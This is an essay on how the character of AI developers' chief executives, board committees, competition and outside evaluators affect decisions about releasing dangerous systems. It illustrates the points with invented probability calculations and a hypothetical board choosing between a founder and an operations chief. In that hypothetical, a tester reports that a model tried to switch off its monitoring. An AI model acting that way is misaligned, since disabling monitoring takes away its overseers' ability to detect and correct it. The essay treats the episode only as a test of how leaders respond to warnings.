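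Amodei made a broader promise when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and would not give in to business or political pressure. This sounds stronger than the policy Anthropic adopted in February, but a chief executive can abandon a statement more easily than a rule that others can enforce.

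Less is known about Meta's delay of one of its Muse models. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had held the model back over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He said this while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. His account is some evidence that Meta responds to warnings, but he had an interest in making that point, and he did not describe the warnings in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

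These decisions also can't be used to rank the leaders. OpenAI announced more pauses than Meta, but it also disclosed more incidents. A company that never pauses may be careless, or it may have had less to react to. The developer with the best record could also be the one that finds or reports the fewest faults.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but the companies signed voluntarily and no court can enforce it.

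A board committee could still be useful. Shareholders who sued Boeing's directors said the board had no committee for aircraft safety. A committee that meets every month and hears directly from the testers would not have to wait for the chief executive to mention a problem. It could also ask the outside auditor to check what the chief executive had told the committee.

The committee's power to act on a problem would depend on who controls the votes. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee can already stop a release, so another committee might add little. At Anthropic, the trust could choose directors who take the job seriously, as long as it keeps its own seats filled. Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX could remove any director who served on such a committee, so its members would owe their positions to the person whose decisions they reviewed.

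## Do the findings hold for AI developers?

There seem to be no studies comparing the traits of AI developers' leaders with how well those leaders handled dangerous systems. Applying the research to them means assuming that results from banks, computer companies and other ordinary firms carry over. Some probably do, but AI developers differ from those firms in what can go wrong, who is in charge, how freely that person can act, how few competitors they have and how hard they compete.

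### Profit and catastrophe

The higher stakes almost certainly make traits matter more. Suppose an overconfident leader estimates a 5 per cent risk of failure at 0.5 per cent. If success gains 10 and failure loses 10, she is still right to go ahead, and her mistake does no harm. If failure loses 1,000, as in the original gamble, the same mistake could be disastrous.

It is much less certain which traits help, because a trait that raises profits could be harmful in a decision about a catastrophe. The private equity investors did better with aggressive candidates, but an AI developer that copied them might reject the person it most needed.

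The bank studies are probably the best guide, and they give a board some, though not conclusive, reason to worry about overconfidence. The link between humble leaders and fewer corporate scandals is also encouraging, but it concerns a kind of harm that happens often enough for researchers to count.

### Founders with a free hand

Many of the chief executives in these studies were hired managers, whereas founders run most of the leading AI developers. If founders vary more than people who rose through the ranks, as Mukunda's theory suggests, their traits should matter more. A founder also picks the early staff and sets their habits, so her influence may continue after she leaves. This argument is plausible, but the evidence mostly concerns presidents. Findings about hired executives may also not apply to founders. In the study of product recalls, the link between share options and recalls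 almost vanished when a founder was in charge.

Founders can be hard to remove, even for a board with the legal power to do it. Entrepreneur Middle East's *From Steve Jobs to Jensen Huang* lists seven technology founders who lost their jobs. Besides Altman and Huang, two of them came back, Jack Dorsey to Twitter after seven years and Steve Jobs to Apple after twelve. These are famous cases, so they don't show how often founders return. The Mint opinion piece *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* argued that Nvidia's directors had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's did in 2023.

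A leader's traits matter more when she has more freedom to act, and the comparisons between countries support this fairly well. But her freedom depends on the decision. The head of an AI developer can usually delay a release by a month on her own authority. To stop development for a year, she would need investors to keep paying for idle computers and engineers to turn down offers from rivals. Her traits therefore probably matter more for a short delay than for a long halt.

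### A handful of companies

A weak link between a trait and good decisions can still be useful to an investor who owns shares in 500 companies, because the exceptions average out, but five leading developers are too few for that. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with sound risk decisions, and outsiders rank the five leaders on it perfectly. On the bell-curve model used earlier, the top-ranked leader would make the soundest risk decisions of the five only about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a leader picked at random.

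Because there are so few AI developers, each leader matters more to everyone else, and research on averages is less useful for judging any one of them. The small number doesn't change how much a trait affects a decision. Studying AI developers directly wouldn't solve the problem, because there are far too few for the comparisons of accident rates described earlier. This difference in number is the most certain of the differences, because its effects follow from arithmetic.

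### Competition

Leaders' traits would hardly matter if competition forced them all to act the same way. Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* offers some evidence that it does. Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, points out that DeepMind's scientific founders met at a lecture on safety, that OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. All three companies are now racing to build more capable systems.

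However, Mallaby's own explanation is that people generally accept risk for the sake of new technology. The founders may also have been alike from the start. The comparison leaves out people too cautious to build a technology they feared, because they would not have founded any of these companies.

Competition can also change what a careful leader thinks she ought to do. Take the leader with the odd test results again, who puts the chance of disaster at 4.8 per cent. Let p be the chance that the flaw is real and q the chance that a rival will release a system with the same flaw if she waits. Waiting now prevents the disaster only if the rival also holds back, so she breaks even when:

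10 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × p × (1 − q)

If no rival is close, q is 0 and she should release only if p is below about 1 per cent. If q is 0.9, the limit rises to about 9 per cent and she should release, so a humble leader and a reckless one would make the same choice.

But her rivals can reason the same way about her, so all of them may release even if each would have preferred that everyone wait. Her traits also affect her estimate of q. A leader who thinks she is more responsible than anyone else will easily persuade herself that a worse company is about to release the same thing.

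One reckless leader can therefore raise the risk of disaster much more than one careful leader can lower it. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous system, releasing any one of the systems is enough to cause a disaster, and each leader has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving release. The chance that at least one leader does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Replacing one leader with someone who never makes this mistake lowers the chance to 34 per cent. Replacing one instead with someone who makes it half the time raises the chance to 67 per cent.

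Competition probably makes leaders' traits matter less overall, but nobody knows by how much. On NPR in September, Helen Toner described the developers as locked in a race and asked whether the public could trust them with "a competitor breathing down their neck". According to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she also called OpenAI's delay of its new model a good decision. OpenAI made that decision during the race, so a developer can sometimes resist the pressure.

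Rules that apply to every developer would make it easier for careful leaders to act cautiously. Hassabis has proposed an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, and Amodei supported the idea in August. According to Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), most of the regulator's board would be independent, and it could withdraw a developer's certification. Christiano thinks that developers can reduce the danger a good deal on their own by slowing down or sharing evidence about risks, but that reducing it to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination.

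### Character or institutions?

Watkins, who wrote the article against "dark personalities", thinks character matters a great deal because a few people make decisions that could affect everyone. His article for IMD illustrates the kind of screening he has in mind with forty statements for leaders to rate themselves on, such as "I am a risk-taker", though he makes clear that this is not a real test.

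Some of the statements would be a poor guide to risk decisions. For example, "I worry a lot about making mistakes" counts as a sign of anxiety, but that worry might be a good quality in someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system. A patient and kind leader who was badly overconfident could also pass easily.

A different argument for the importance of character is that, at almost every point in the race, a developer can gain influence by giving up some safety. A leader's willingness to give up power for safety therefore matters more than her hopes for the distant future, which she can act on only if her company wins. Paying for safety research that also improves the product is weak evidence of this willingness, much weaker than delaying a product while a rival takes her customers.

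The standard traits don't cover this willingness to give up a lead. A humble leader may listen to every warning and still refuse to fall behind, while a vain one might give up a lead if she expected to be admired for it. But researchers have no tested measure of this willingness, and a leader who often gives up power may soon run a company that is no longer powerful enough to be a concern.

Toner disagrees, and told The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 that she would vote to dismiss Altman again. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said people would be in a bad position if their hopes for the future rested on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures, with more people and more points of view involved.

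In *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, Freese (2026) compares AI with food and air travel. Nobody relies on a food company's chief executive to care strongly about salmonella, because there are rules, inspectors and lawsuits. She adds that a responsible chief executive can leave and a cautious founder can change her mind.

The comparison is fair but limited, because inspectors know what salmonella is and how to test for it, while Toner told NPR that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely. A rule can require a developer to run a test, but somebody still has to interpret an odd result.

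People also run the institutions. 24 Канал's *Удар від своїх* recounts the case of Michael Woodford, who became chief executive of the Japanese camera maker Olympus in 2011 and started asking about suspicious payments. The board dismissed him about two weeks later. Olympus cited disagreements over management, but Woodford said he was dismissed for asking questions. An independent commission later put the company's hidden losses at more than $1.7 billion. The board had used its power to remove a leader against the person who was trying to uncover the problem.

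A small calculation suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a leader would approve a dangerous release 20 per cent of the time, and a safety committee that can stop her also makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a dangerous release gets past both of them 4 per cent of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Now suppose the leader picked the committee herself, and it goes along with 80 per cent of her mistakes. The figure rises to 16 per cent. If a leader who makes half as many mistakes had that committee, the figure would be 8 per cent, still twice as high as for the worse leader with an independent one. With the independent committee, the better leader's figure would be 2 per cent.

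On these invented figures, the committee's independence matters more than the choice between the two leaders, which supports Toner's view. But the better leader still halves the risk with either committee, and someone has to choose committee members who will stand up to her. Watkins also wants oversight, by what he calls "lighter and wiser personalities", and Toner's vote in 2023 was a judgement about one leader's candour. They disagree mainly about where to put most of the effort. Institutions seem the better choice, because outsiders can check who appointed a committee much more easily than they can check a person's character.

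### Charisma and money

The best argument for a charismatic leader is that a careful company has little influence over the most capable systems if it can't afford to build them, as OpenAI's early history illustrates. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and when it needed investors in 2019 it set up a company with capped returns under the nonprofit board's control. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine article that draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, describes how this structure was designed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors, even though OpenAI still needed their money to train its models. Altman was good at winning investors over, and he began courting Microsoft in 2018.

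Persuasion was not enough to raise the money, however. According to the article, Bill Gates was unimpressed by an AI that played games and a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. OpenAI's researchers decided to train a larger language model on more data to win his support, so the need for money became a reason to build a more capable system.

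A humble leader might find it harder to raise money, because investors tend to expect little of humble chief executives. A board that cares about safety has to weigh this against the risk that a persuasive leader will talk the board, or herself, out of being careful.

Suppose the company makes the world safer by some amount if it stays at the frontier and stays careful, and more dangerous by the same amount if it stays at the frontier but becomes careless. If it drops out, it makes no difference. Under the humble leader, it has a 50 per cent chance of staying at the frontier and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of staying careful. The expected benefit is:

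0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

Under the charismatic leader, the developer has an 80 per cent chance of staying at the frontier. If c is the chance that she stays careful, her expected benefit is 0.8 × (2c − 1), which equals 0.4 when c is 75 per cent. The board should choose her if it thinks c is above 75 per cent, and the humble leader otherwise.

The figures are made up, but the calculation shows that the board would have to know whether the company will remain careful. Charisma makes the company more influential, which is good only if the company stays careful. A board that has no idea whether it will should count the extra money as a danger as much as an advantage. The board may also be able to avoid the choice by letting a persuasive colleague raise the money while someone else decides on releases, though the fundraiser could then threaten to leave if she disliked a decision.

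### Are public warnings evidence of caution?

Several heads of AI developers have said that their own technology could kill everyone. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that these warnings are sincere, contrary to critics who call them marketing or an attempt to get laws that would keep out smaller rivals. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk in 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Many people with nothing to sell share his concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 per cent or more.

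This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says, since he had no company to promote in 2013. But a leader can sincerely believe a technology is dangerous and still build it recklessly. The newsletter Obsolete criticised Amodei for pursuing, without first asking the public, a technology he thought might cause extinction. Earlier that day, Amodei had written in response to an Axios report that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI and that he constantly says so in his essays.

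Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to executives' predictions more generally. In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, she argues that they work as commands, because people who believe AI will take over their work buy the product, which helps the prediction come true. This can happen even when the executive is sincere.

A warning is evidence of caution only if careful leaders are more likely to give one than careless leaders are. If a board thinks a leader has a 50 per cent chance of being careful, and 90 per cent of careful leaders and 80 per cent of careless ones talk about the dangers, hearing her do so raises that chance only to 53 per cent. If 40 per cent of careful leaders and 10 per cent of careless ones would do something expensive, such as giving up a profitable launch, seeing her do it raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent.

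Researchers call such acts costly signals. A 2023 brief that Toner wrote with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** A company makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** It pays at the start, for example by building facilities to test its systems.
- **Instalment costs:** It takes on a cost that it will have to keep paying later, such as continued checks on its systems.
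- **Reducible costs:** It pays at the start but may earn the money back, for example by designing models that are easier to understand.

A leader's promises are worth more once outsiders can compare them with what her company did. In September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the agreements but said that the access fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which are separate from that pledge.

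Lobbying is also useful evidence, because a draft law shows better than a speech how much outside control a company will accept. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticised Anthropic for circulating a draft federal law that he thought would make it very hard to stop a dangerous developer. Under the draft, he said, the government could halt a model's training only by persuading a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing milder would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. This is a critic's account of a leaked text. Amodei had told CBS in September that he feared a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, which might be a reason to want strict limits on such orders.

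### A founder or an operations chief

An AI developer's board that is free to choose its next chief executive might have two candidates. One is the founder, who has raised billions of dollars and often speaks on television about the dangers of AI. The other is the head of operations, who runs the data centres and has given only two interviews. Some directors admire the founder's conviction, while others think the operations chief must be more careful because she is quiet. Neither trait is good evidence of how soundly a candidate would make decisions about risk.

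The board should start with how each candidate handled bad news, by asking for the records of the last ten serious warnings that reached each of them and talking to the people who gave the warnings. This evidence favours the founder. When a tester reported that a model had tried to switch off its monitoring, she met him the same day and postponed a launch she had already announced. The operations chief took twelve days to respond to a similar report, though she then made the right decision.

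Records like these can be hard to interpret. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. A director who knew only this could not tell whether the company had punished the researchers for reporting bad news or dismissed them for misconduct. She would need to see what they had reported, who had read it and what happened next.

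The imaginary board then checks how candid each candidate has been with the people who oversee her. A year ago the founder told the directors that all the safety tests on a model were finished, when two had not started. She says her staff had misinformed her, but emails show that she had known for a week. The operations chief once told the board about a security lapse in her own department before anyone else had noticed it. This strongly favours the operations chief, because a board can make up for a leader's other weaknesses if it knows about them, but not if she misleads it.

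Finally, the board looks for decisions that required a personal sacrifice. In an earlier job, the operations chief gave up a promotion rather than sign a safety report she thought was misleading, and two former colleagues confirm this. The founder has done nothing comparable, but she may never have faced such a choice, so this is slight evidence in favor of the operations chief.

The directors can put rough numbers on these judgements. They start with even odds on which candidate would handle a serious warning better. They think the record on bad news is twice as likely if the founder is the better choice, the record on candour five times as likely if the operations chief is, and the promotion one and a half times as likely if she is. The odds in favour of the operations chief are then:

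1 × ½ × 5 × 1.5 = 3.75

That is a 79 per cent chance that she is the better choice. This figure depends on the three pieces of evidence being independent, which is doubtful if the same director judged all three. But writing the numbers down makes it harder for the founder's charm to influence every item, and it shows which fact to check most carefully. If the emails were about a different model, and the founder had made an honest mistake, the evidence on candour might favour neither candidate. Her odds would then fall to 0.75, putting the founder slightly ahead.

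Whoever becomes chief executive, the board needs a safety committee that she didn't choose, with the power to stop a release. Testers should be able to reach the committee without her permission. Nvidia's board took a similar step when it reinstated Huang. According to Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime*, the board set up a committee of only independent directors to oversee national security risks and began looking for a compliance chief who would report to a board committee. The board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour, as Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reported, but it let the independent investigation continue.

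The board also needs outside evaluators who can publish unwelcome results. Under one of OpenAI's new agreements, the company can ask the evaluator Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not a finding that merely makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Terms like these matter most when the chief executive is good at explaining problems away.

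If the board chooses the operations chief, it should expect investors to doubt her and some of the founder's admirers to threaten to leave. It should decide beforehand how much of its evidence it can share with the staff, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. It should also agree beforehand to publicly defend her first delay.
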